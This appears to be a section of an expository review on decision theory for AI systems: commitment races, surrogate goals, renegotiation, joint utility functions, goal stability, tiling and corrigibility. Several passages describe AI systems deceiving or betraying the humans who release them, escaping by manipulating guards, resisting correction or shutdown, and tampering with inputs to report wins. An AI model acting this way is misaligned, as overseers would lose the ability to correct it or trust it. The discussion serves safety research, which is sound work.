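An agent can also seek better terms by threatening to harm its partner. Carrying out such a threat usually harms both sides, so it is puzzling that rational agents would ever do it. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses research on war to examine this question. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. One has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. War is worth 40 to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker one. If they instead let a simulation they both trust decide who gets the territory, the stronger country can expect 60 and the weaker one 40. They might still fight if they can't commit to accepting the result, or if each has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it.

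If an AI system could bind itself by editing its code, it could keep agreements more easily, but its threats would also be more credible. In Clifton's version of the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10.

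Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences can end up racing to commit first. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they usually give in to credible threats themselves, so whoever commits first can control what the other does. Here "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the other's commitments, which may differ from the order in time. The race encourages agents to commit before they have thought carefully, and two of them may unknowingly make incompatible commitments.

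Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each program themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up at war. If they were dividing the $100 described above, the amount in dispute would be $4.87.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a similar case in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. They could have made their demands conditional, so that each successor would back down if it found that the other's commitment was incompatible with its own. But others can make high demands to exploit an agent that backs down, so each system may still prefer to commit unconditionally.

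Kokotajlo argues that even if advanced AI systems see this danger, they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well, because each benefits from committing early even though they would collectively benefit from waiting. People rarely get locked into devastating threats, but they can't bind themselves for life by changing a few lines of code, as an AI system might. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

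Updateless decision theory could weaken the race to commit first because an updateless agent can choose a policy that makes threats unprofitable. Suppose the drivers in Chicken regard 0 as the fair payoff, and one throws away the steering wheel. The other can swerve with a probability just below 10/11. The committed driver then expects slightly less than 0 and would have done better not to commit. It makes no difference who commits first. But if the other driver commits anyway, the driver who uses this policy expects about −1.8, compared with −1 from always swerving, because the two crash about 9% of the time.

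Kokotajlo thinks updateless reasoning can also make the race worse. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, which gives an agent a strong reason to do it as early as possible. No real agent can work out every consequence of its policy first, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory and other agents' programs before it commits. An agent that thinks for too long may learn that a rival will never yield and choose a policy of giving in, but one that commits too soon may get stuck with a bad policy. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and he is now glad he couldn't bind himself to it.

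An agent can avoid giving in to a rival's commitments by reasoning updatelessly, which here means ignoring what it has learned about them. This reduces the rival's reward for committing early. But if both agents reason this way and have very different ideas of fairness, their policies will often be incompatible and lead to conflict.

### Making threats less harmful

Agents that can't agree on a fair division might still agree to make conflict less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, however the bargaining would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the idea for people who delegate their bargaining to representatives. These people agree to change the game their representatives play, and they all benefit even though they can't predict how it will be played. The Center on Long-Term Risk sums up the approach as making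 conflict less harmful while bargaining as if it were as harmful as before.

Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017, and the Effective Altruism Foundation describes the proposal in its 2019 research agenda. An agent adopts a goal it previously had no reason to care about, so that others will threaten this goal instead of the things it originally valued.

Suppose a Threatener demands 4 units of money from a Target. If the Target refuses, the Threatener can pay 2 units to destroy something worth 50 to the Target. The Target gives in 80% of the time. On average, the Threatener gains 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2, or 2.8, and the Target loses 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50, or 13.2.

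The Target now adopts the goal of preserving a worthless computer file. It responds to a threat to delete the file exactly as it would to a threat to destroy the valuable thing, so it still gives in 80% of the time. Deleting the file costs the Threatener 1.9, while destroying the valuable thing would cost it 2. The Threatener therefore prefers to threaten the file, which yields 2.82 on average. By its original goals, the Target loses only the money it hands over, which averages 3.2.

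This improvement is safe because it doesn't depend on the 80% figure. If the Target gives in with probability g, the change saves the Target 50 × (1 − g) and the Threatener 0.1 × (1 − g), so neither can be worse off, whatever g is. The two don't need to agree on whether the demand was fair, and the Target doesn't become easier to exploit.

But the Target must respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. If it gave in to threats against the file only half the time, those threats would earn the Threatener just 1.05, so the Threatener would go back to threatening the valuable thing. If it gave in 90% of the time, it would hand over more money than before and make threats more profitable.

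The Effective Altruism Foundation discusses several other obstacles. The Threatener has to believe that the Target will act on the surrogate goal, which is hard to show if an AI system's goals are difficult to identify. The Target might also adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third to protect the second, and so on. Each new goal has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the one before, so the Target could end up giving away much more than it would with a single surrogate goal.

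This is also in tension with the idea that a stable decision function lets an agent keep its goals. An agent normally has reason to preserve its utility function, but here it deliberately changes what it pursues in order to protect what it originally valued. Once it really cares about the file, though, it may spend resources guarding it that it would have used elsewhere under its original goals.

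The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the Target could avoid this by changing only how it responds to threats. It would give in to threats against the file as often as it would have given in to the original threats, without caring about the file in any other situation. This is a change to its decision function, but a Threatener may find it less convincing than a real change of goals. (Whether altered preferences are a danger to an agent's goals more generally is a separate question.)

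### Renegotiation and the incentive to demand more

In 2024, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied renegotiation, another option for programs that can read each other's code. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a renegotiation program bargains as it originally would have, unless its opponent is also a renegotiation program and their demands lead to conflict. In that case, both programs propose outcomes that are better for both than the conflict. If their proposals match, they adopt the proposed outcome.

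Suppose agents A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands 50% and B demands 80%, so they can't agree. Under their original programs, B would set off a doomsday device. If they use renegotiation programs instead, they make the same demands, but when negotiations fail, they agree to fight for control without doomsday devices.

Programs have to choose among many such improvements, which creates another bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would still choose to take part and would do at least as well as if it had fully accepted the other's demand. In the example, A would do at least as well as with a 20% share, and B at least as well as with 50%. Each agent offers a set of fallback outcomes, none of which is better for its opponent than fully accepting the agent's demand. The opponent therefore gains nothing by provoking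 a conflict to reach one of them.

These results depend on assumptions about what the agents believe and whether they can verify what others would have done in different circumstances. It is also unclear how well the approach works if one agent commits first. An agent that refuses to take part might bargain more aggressively against agents that do, because those agents have made conflict less damaging.

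An agent that takes part might also raise its own demands, much as people with insurance may take more risks. A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off only compared with the demands they would otherwise have made. If they all demand more because they expect conflict to be less harmful, they may not benefit.

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore asks when an agent's partners should agree to such an arrangement. One possible condition is that the agent makes the same demands whether or not its partner takes part. A stricter one is that the agent's demands also don't depend on whether it expects its partner to take part. It is unclear whether the stricter condition is necessary. If it is, developers may have to avoid letting the prospect of surrogate goals affect decisions they make years earlier, while still building the AI system.

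### How early choices could rule these improvements out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, since all parties benefit. It worries that people or earlier AI systems might accidentally prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, as a safety measure. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, the surviving system could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could add an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult humans.

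Agents may also make their commitments in the wrong order. An agent that plans to adopt a surrogate goal only after deciding what to demand expects that nothing it values will be at risk, so it has less reason to moderate its demands. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, it chooses its demands while it cares about what others will threaten. Partners might accept the arrangement only in the second case, so delaying the surrogate goal could make the arrangement impossible.

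The Center's researchers plan to test whether AI models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or reason badly about these improvements. They also want to collect scenarios in which this could happen, turn them into a checklist, and explain the problem to staff at AI companies. They are preparing to delegate more of the research to AI systems and are developing a benchmark to show which tasks the systems can handle. Their informal impression so far is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

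They acknowledge that their interventions could backfire, for example by making AI systems delay commitments that would have helped. They also leave open how an AI system's views on decision theory would affect its willingness to use these improvements. Because such views don't necessarily correct themselves, the attitudes of early AI systems or their developers could influence how much later systems cooperate.

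### Agreeing on a joint utility function

Two agents could also avoid conflict by building a single successor to act for both. The economist John Harsanyi's work suggests giving the successor a weighted sum of their utility functions, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. The agents would then only have to bargain over the weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights can be a bad choice when the agents have different beliefs.

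In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint and a 10% chance of a green one. Bob assigns the reverse probabilities. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan before the robot looks.

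A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities won't follow this plan. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake evenly. If her weight is higher, she gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot can mix an even split with giving everything to one of them. Critch proved that under each of these policies, at least one of them expects to do worse than under the colour-based plan.

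His theorem states what every Pareto-optimal policy must do. The robot has to use Alice's beliefs to estimate how well an action serves Alice, and Bob's beliefs to estimate how well it serves Bob. It must also adjust their weights as it makes observations:

current weight of j = wⱼ × Pⱼ(o | do(a))

Here wⱼ is the starting weight of person j, and Pⱼ(o | do(a)) is the probability that person j assigned to the robot's observations o, given its past actions a. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has nine times Bob's weight, so the robot gives her the cake.

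The proof uses an imaginary coin, weighted by w₁ and w₂. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as she believes and the robot should maximise her utility. If it lands on Bob's side, the world works as he believes and the robot should maximise his. Every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for an agent that faces this combined problem without seeing how the coin landed. As the agent makes observations, it updates its beliefs about the coin by Bayes' rule, which shifts the weights towards whoever predicted the observations better. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights never change relative to each other and Harsanyi's formula is correct.

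In effect, the robot settles a bet, and the loser may want to back out. Once the robot has observed red, Bob would prefer to renegotiate, even though he endorsed the policy earlier. The agreement works only if neither partner can take back control of the robot. Policy selection requires the same kind of commitment from a single agent.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account, yet still disagree. If Bob had evidence that Alice lacked, she would want to learn from it instead of betting against him. People might also misreport their beliefs or goals to gain influence over the robot. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy of serving only Alice is also Pareto optimal, so the two still have to bargain over how much weight each gets. Critch adds that his model assumes a clear boundary between the machine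 and its environment, so it doesn't cover machines that others can copy or simulate.

### What cooperation between such agents offers humans

Soares argues that it is a mistake to expect an AI system with different goals to treat humans well because it uses a logical decision theory. Such a system cooperates in dilemmas where a CDT agent would defect, which leads some people to hope that it would leave humanity at least a few stars. But a system that wants only paperclips cooperates when it expects this to produce more paperclips, and it exploits anyone who would cooperate with it unconditionally. Similarly, it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the Predictor filled box B regardless of what the system would choose.

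Humans decide whether to release the system, so they could ask for half the universe in return. Once released, the system would get half the universe by honouring the deal and all of it by breaking the deal. It therefore has reason to honour the deal only if humans are more than twice as likely to release it when it would keep its promise as when it would not. If they can't tell honest systems from deceptive ones, the two probabilities are equal, and the system does better by betraying them. Soares also expects a superintelligent system to have easier ways to escape, such as manipulating the people guarding it.

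One reply is that humans could learn to read the system well enough to tell whether it would keep its word. Soares answers that anyone who understood AI minds that well could probably build a system with good goals and wouldn't need to bargain. This may be wrong, since checking a system might be easier than designing one. He admits he isn't certain, but points out that humans would also need to specify what they wanted in terms the system could act on, which is much of the problem of giving it good goals.

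Humans could ask for less. If they ask for a share s of the universe, the system has reason to honour the deal when h × (1 − s) is greater than b, so a small share requires only a small difference between h and b. Soares estimates that one star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, but he argues that humans with a slight ability to recognise honest systems might not get even that much. The system can later study the people who released it and become almost certain that their decision didn't depend on whether it would keep its promise. It could then follow a policy of honouring the deal only if their decision did depend on this.

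Another proposal relies on the system not knowing whether it is in a simulation. Humans could promise that if they survive, they will run many copies of the system and reward the copies that treat humans well. Soares considers an offer in which the system gives up half the universe and humans spend 1% of the universe on paperclips. The system would get 51% of the universe for paperclips, but it could get 100% by refusing. Humans could instead threaten to punish the copies, but he expects such a system to refuse, since giving in would encourage others to threaten it.

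Distant civilisations might care about humans and offer the system something in exchange for sparing them. Soares thinks this is possible on a small scale, but humans would then survive because of those civilisations' compassion. He also doubts the separate hope that training will make AI systems kind. That hope is about the systems' goals, and a better decision function would not make an unkind system kind.

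## Whether a stable decision theory keeps an agent's goals intact

A better decision function does not give an agent good goals, but it might help the agent keep the goals it has. The argument for this has four steps:

1. An agent keeps its goals if it judges every change to itself by its present goals.
2. A flawed decision function gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself anyway, as a CDT agent does before someone copies it.
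3. Each rewrite may alter what the agent pursues.
4. A decision function that needs no rewriting removes that reason, and so protects the agent's goals.

The third step is vague, because rewriting can distort goals in at least three ways. The agent's optimization target can drift while its preferences stay the same. The agent can deliberately change its preferences to gain an advantage over others. Or it can make a mistake when it builds a successor. A stable decision function protects against some of these better than others.

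### When an agent keeps its utility function

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argues that a capable agent will usually try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. He imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to make it enjoy burning them. The agent foresees that the change would lead to burnt books, which its present utility function rates badly, so it resists even if it doesn't value that utility function for its own sake.

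Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem and found two kinds of agent for which it fails. In one of their models, an agent chooses both an action and its next utility function at every step. The agent they call realistic gives an action a at time t the value

Q(a) = E[uₜ + γ × Vₜ(πₜ₊₁)]

Here uₜ is the agent's present utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1, and γ discounts the future. Vₜ(πₜ₊₁) is the value, measured by uₜ, of the policy the agent will follow after the change. A "hedonistic" agent instead scores the future with the utility function it will have then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will keep following its present policy even if it modifies itself.

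Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that earns rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to 1 in every situation. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and ordinary play earns 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 6. After the change, the program would play carelessly and earn, say, 0.1 per step by its original utility function.

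| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of submitting the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Submits it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

The ignorant agent doesn't want to change itself, but it may damage itself by accident because it sees no difference between changing and staying the same. For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues proved that every version it turns itself into will also act optimally by the original utility function. In 2012, Bill Hibbard had shown only that an agent has at least one optimal policy that doesn't modify the agent, which is also true of ignorant agents.

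The theorem protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it, so a realistic chess program might still tamper with the board software to make it report wins. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it and how.

The first step of the argument therefore holds for an agent that foresees the effects of an edit and judges them by its present utility function. But a CDT agent can do both. It edits itself to cooperate with its future copy because it expects to do better by its present utility function, which the edited program keeps. Its flawed decision function gives it a reason to replace that function but not its goals. The third step needs another source of danger.

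### Drift with the preferences unchanged

One possible example of an agent's goals changing is the drift that Soares and Fallenstein describe, in which a causal decision theory (CDT) agent optimizes for something different after someone copies the agent, although its preferences stay the same.

A stable decision function prevents this drift, almost by definition. An updateless agent always evaluates its policy from the same starting point, so its earlier and later calculations agree. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT itself would prescribe essentially the same policy selection to stop the drift.

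However, a stable optimization target can still be a bad one. A CDT agent that selected policies would still pay in Retro Blackmail, where the blackmailer works from the agent's original code. It is also debatable whether this kind of drift distorts the agent's goals. The agent that defects against its copy still has the same goals but achieves them less well. People who rely on the agent lose out either way, so they may not care about the difference, but protecting the optimization target is not the same as protecting the utility function.

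### Changing preferences to influence others

An agent can also have a good reason to change its utility function. *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007), by the economists Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel, studies players who act on distorted versions of their true payoffs. It proves that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player, because the other players observe the distorted preferences and change what they do. Payoffs are nearly flat around the player's best choice, so a very small distortion directly lowers the player's payoff by almost nothing, while the others' reaction can change it by more.

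The Cournot game that Yao and colleagues gave to language models can illustrate the theorem. Each of two firms earns its output multiplied by (15 minus total output), and in equilibrium each produces 5 and earns 25. Suppose that firm 1 edits its utility function to include a bonus of b for every unit it produces, and firm 2 sees the edit. In the new equilibrium, firm 1 produces 5 + 2b/3 and firm 2 produces 5 − b/3. Firm 1's true profit is

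(5 + 2b/3) × (5 − b/3)

This is highest when b is 3.75. Firm 1 then produces 7.5 and earns about 28.1, while firm 2 cuts its output to 3.75 and earns about 14.1.

If firm 2 can't see the edit, it still produces 5. Firm 1's profit is then 25 − b²/4, so any bonus lowers it. The main theorem depends on opponents observing preferences, although Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel also showed that distorted preferences can persist when opponents observe them imperfectly. If both firms edit themselves and can see each other's edits, each does best with a bonus of 3. Each then produces 6 and earns 18, less than the 25 it earned before the edits.

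Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, who were mainly interested in evolution, concluded that selection for high true payoffs will not eliminate distorted preferences. An agent that can edit itself could adopt such preferences on purpose. Omohundro made an exception for these cases, in which an agent might make itself want revenge even when taking it would harm the agent, and show this to potential attackers. Surrogate goals are a more benign example.

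Firm 1 judges the edit by its present utility function and still makes it. This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations can depend on its actions in the world but not on how it has modified itself. They consider this reasonable if nothing outside the agent can detect its internal changes. A partner that reads the agent's code violates the assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply in the program games where cooperation is easiest to establish.

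*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a test for this kind of incentive. When a state is worth more to the agent with its goal altered than with its goal preserved, the test lowers the higher value to match the lower one. If this changes which actions are best, the goal encourages tampering. Firm 1 fails the test because its edit raises its profit from 25 to 28.1, and it would have no reason to prefer the edit if the extra 3.1 didn't count.

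A stable decision function can remove part of an agent's motive to change its own goals. Firm 2 reduces its output because it expects firm 1 to produce 7.5. If firm 1 uses CDT, it can't credibly promise this, because once firm 2 is producing 3.75, firm 1 would earn more by producing 5.625. It needs the artificial taste for output to follow through. An updateless firm can adopt and keep a policy of producing 7.5 while caring only about profit. If firm 2 can predict that policy, the updateless firm earns the same 28.1 without changing its utility function. Two copies using a logical decision theory would earn more in total, because each would produce 3.75 and earn 28.1.

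This works only if others respond to what the agent will do. If firm 2 can inspect firm 1's utility function but can't work out its policy, firm 1 still gains by editing its goals. If two different updateless firms each adopt a policy of producing 7.5, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything, which is another form of the commitment race.

### Why an agent may distrust its successor

An agent with a perfectly stable decision function would still have reasons to rewrite itself. It might want faster code, more memory or a better model of the world. Suppose each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the agent's goals and these chances are independent. After 1,000 rewrites, the goals have a 36.8% chance of being intact. If a stable decision function made ten of the rewrites unnecessary, the chance would rise only to 37.1%. The fourth step of the argument fails because removing one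 reason for rewriting leaves the others in place.

So much depends on whether the agent can tell a good successor from a bad one. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein explain that the agent can't check what the successor would do in every situation, because then it would already know how to do those things and the successor would be no smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent has to trust the successor on general grounds, without predicting each of its actions.

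Suppose a program acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. To build a successor that follows the same rule, it needs a proof that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If the two use the same proof system, this statement has the form "if p is provable, then p is true". By Löb's theorem, the program can prove such a statement only if it can already prove p. It could therefore approve the successor only by proving in advance that each of the successor's actions was safe.

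A program can approve a successor whose proof system is weaker than its own. That successor must then give its own successor an even weaker system, so a program that starts ten levels above the weakest useful system can approve a chain of only ten successors. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. They say an agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor like itself, which can approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

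The decline can be avoided. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which each agent in an infinite series proves that it is right to activate the next, and none falls below a fixed level of strength. The paper also considers letting the successor think but not act, so that the original agent keeps control. For a program that edits itself, this might mean putting some parts of its code off limits.

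Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning, and presents two logics that avoid the problem. Löb's theorem follows from three ordinary rules about proof together with self-referring sentences, so any logic that avoids it has to weaken at least one of these. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) keeps the usual rules but has the program prove that there will be safety proofs in the future, rather than prove directly that its successor is safe. The post describes the method as brittle and the idea behind it as old.

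Real agents will mostly reason with probabilities, and researchers differ on how much of the obstacle then remains. Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that many of the difficulties carried over to early systems that assign probabilities to logical statements. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem itself does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But an agent that escapes the theorem may still lack grounds for trust, and Armstrong did not prove that any agent would tile.

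### Tiling results from 2025 and 2026

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives some results of this kind for updateless decision theory. In the paper, one version of an agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify that other version, it would not prefer to. An agent's properties tile if its earlier versions trust its later ones.

The simplest theorem covers the revised UDT, in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks. For any plan in which the agent edits itself, there is then another with the same outward behaviour and no edit. For example, a robot that would have altered its circuits with a soldering iron could pretend to solder and then act as the altered robot would have. The two plans have the same payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to edit itself.

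Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying. The agent trusts its later versions only because it has already made all their decisions, which conflicts with the Vingean principle. The 2009 version of UDT, which chooses one response at a time, is more realistic in this respect but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other occasion, it presses red now. An agent that foresaw this would want to edit itself.

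Demski and colleagues' most developed theorem therefore assumes that no such coordination failures arise. It also allows each edit to change only one response, and forbids edits that trigger further edits. Finally, it assumes the agent knows that it will follow its decision rule, and how good the resulting action will be, without knowing what the action is. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and admit that this assumption comes close to violating the principle they wanted to respect. They call their results "mathematical sketches".

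Demski and colleagues also want to extend the results to agents with limited time to think. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, which may be almost arbitrary if it has not yet had time to reason. Their example is a version of counterfactual mugging that costs $10 and pays $100. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if heads is less than 10/11 likely. If the predictor instead averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips it saw and pay. They would like an agent to treat its own further thinking similarly, using what it works out unless there is a good reason not to. They have not proved that such an agent tiles.

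*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript that builds on their work, claims to relax the chess-move assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its future choice by at most some amount, it will overrate an edit by at most that amount. It then argues that an agent that learns from experience will make smaller errors on average, so its average preference for editing itself falls to zero. This requires either that the decision problem meet certain conditions or that the agent commit to exploring every option indefinitely. Even if the proofs are correct, the agent could still prefer an edit on rare occasions, and a single irreversible edit could corrupt its goals.

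All these theorems use the same utility function to score every policy. They show that the agent sees no gain in making itself behave differently, including by changing its goals, when it foresees the effects of the change. They don't show that it will notice when an edit has effects it did not foresee. They also assume that payoffs depend only on behaviour, so they don't apply to the Cournot firm whose rival reads its utility function.

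*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, no algorithm can correctly predict, for every program known to have some desirable property, whether the program will still have that property after its next self-modification. One such property is answering every input, which a program would lose if an edit left it able to answer only the input 0. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs compute.

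As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe. An agent could accept only the edits it can verify, so it doesn't need a method that works for every program, though it would miss some improvements. A stable decision function makes this caution easier to maintain, because the agent doesn't urgently need to repair its way of choosing, but the agent still needs a way to verify edits.

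### Approving a successor and cooperating with a stranger

The obstacle to trusting a successor involves the same theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate. *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a LessWrong post, argues that approving a successor and cooperating with another AI are the same problem. In both cases, an agent needs to know that another system's actions will serve the agent's own utility function, but it can't fully predict a system as complex as itself. The post concludes that an agent might as well evaluate a proposed edit to itself with the same code it uses to play games against other agents.

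If this is right, a good theory of cooperation between different AI systems would also be a theory of stable self-modification, and neither problem could be much easier than the other. Anyone concerned with keeping an agent's goals intact would then have a strong reason to work on cooperation. The connection would also be discouraging, because cooperation between maximisers with different code remains unsolved.

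*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, notes that for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, its future self is another part of its environment. The paper treats a human building an AI system and an AI system building its successor as cases of delegating to something that may be more capable. Demski and colleagues later extended the comparison to trust between separate agents and to an AI system's willingness to let humans act without interference.

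In the comments on the LessWrong post, one commenter objects that an agent knows the goals of a successor it has built, while a stranger may supply fake source code. A respondent agrees that an agent can rule out fake code by building its successor inside a simulated environment and examining every part of it, but adds that the agent may still be unable to work out what the code will do. Another commenter points out that parents have only a hazy understanding of what their children will want.

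The two problems also differ in what a proof accomplishes. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate, and this makes the joint proof possible. But a successor's proof that a bridge design is safe has no effect on whether the bridge stands. Löb's theorem helps when proving a statement leads the programs to make it true, but is an obstacle when the statement's truth depends on the rest of the world. FairBot's proof therefore can't simply be reused, though methods of cooperation might still lead to a solution, as the post suggests.

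Cooperating with a partner also requires bargaining, because the partner has its own goals and has to get something in return, whereas an agent can choose its successor's goals. Both problems arise when two agents build a joint successor, since each has to approve it and they have to bargain over its goals. A theory of trust would therefore be useful for both problems, but it would not by itself settle the terms between agents that want different things.

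### Keeping the wrong goals

Stability preserves whatever goals the agent has, including bad ones. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function, for the same reason that it refuses to make itself satisfied with everything. Everitt and colleagues call this a drawback of the agents they otherwise recommend. They add that if an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, the agent may edit itself to stop learning.

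Soares and Fallenstein regard resistance to correction as the default and doubt that simple remedies will work. If the designers penalise deception, the agent has a reason to find behaviour that misleads them without meeting the definition of deception. If they make the agent uncertain about what is right, it may still resist changes to how it handles that uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein would prefer an agent that reasons as if it were incomplete and possibly flawed, so that it has no incentive to interfere with correction. They call such reasoning corrigible.

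A CDT agent with the wrong goals would also resist correction, so the problem isn't specific to stable decision functions. But stability could make it worse, because the designers may want to correct the decision function itself, and an agent that sees no reason to replace it has no reason to help. An updateless agent may also be harder to pressure. If designers threaten to shut down a CDT agent unless it accepts a correction, it gives in whenever it considers shutdown worse than the correction. An updateless agent might refuse if it thinks the designers make such threats only because they expect agents to give in.

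An agent can become resistant to correction without any change to its utility function. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides a self-modifying agent into five parts: the hypotheses it can represent, its learning algorithm, its memory, its source of reward, and the part that decides which edits to accept. Edits that improve the agent's performance now may damage its ability to learn later. For example, if it expands the range of hypotheses it considers without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer be enough to teach it the general lesson.

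It may be possible to design a stable agent that preserves its own openness to correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* studies goals that give an agent no reason to avoid updates sent through a designated channel. It calls such a goal recursively corrigible if any agents that the goal gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. This is a tiling condition in which each agent passes on acceptance of correction to the agents it creates. If designers could meet this condition, stability would help them, because the agent would not remove its own openness to correction. But they would have to get this property right before the agent became stable, because a stable agent that lacked it would have no reason to add it.

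### Systems that change through training

The other main objection is that today's AI systems don't rewrite themselves in this way. Developers change a language model by training it, which adjusts billions of numerical parameters. The model doesn't compare the old and new versions or approve the change. Training could therefore replace a model's decision function even if the model would never choose to replace it.

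Systems that do modify themselves often work within narrow limits. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents a design that freezes the underlying model and lets the agent change only the surrounding software and a small add-on that steers the model. Each change must pass a statistical test that keeps the total risk of error within a fixed limit and leaves an auditable record. These tests can only select among things the frozen model can already do. The protection comes from the restrictions and tests, not from the agent's decision theory.

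AI systems are doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. AI companies say their models now write much of their code, and OpenAI has said it wants to automate AI research. People still direct the work and set the research priorities.

The trend weakens the objection but does not remove it. An AI system that writes code for training or testing the next model has some influence on how that model turns out, and it could introduce errors that nobody notices. A stable decision function does little to prevent such mistakes in building a successor. But a model can write much of the code without choosing its successor's goals or deciding which version to keep. A few decisions about what to reward in training may affect those goals more than most of the code does.

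The argument about stable decision functions would apply more directly if developers let AI systems decide how to build their successors. A system that used causal decision theory might then give its successor a different decision rule, because it expected others to copy the successor or predict its behaviour. A system with a stable decision function would not have that reason to change the rule. Whether the successor kept the original goals would still depend on how well the system understood what it was building, and on whether those goals were the right ones to pass on.
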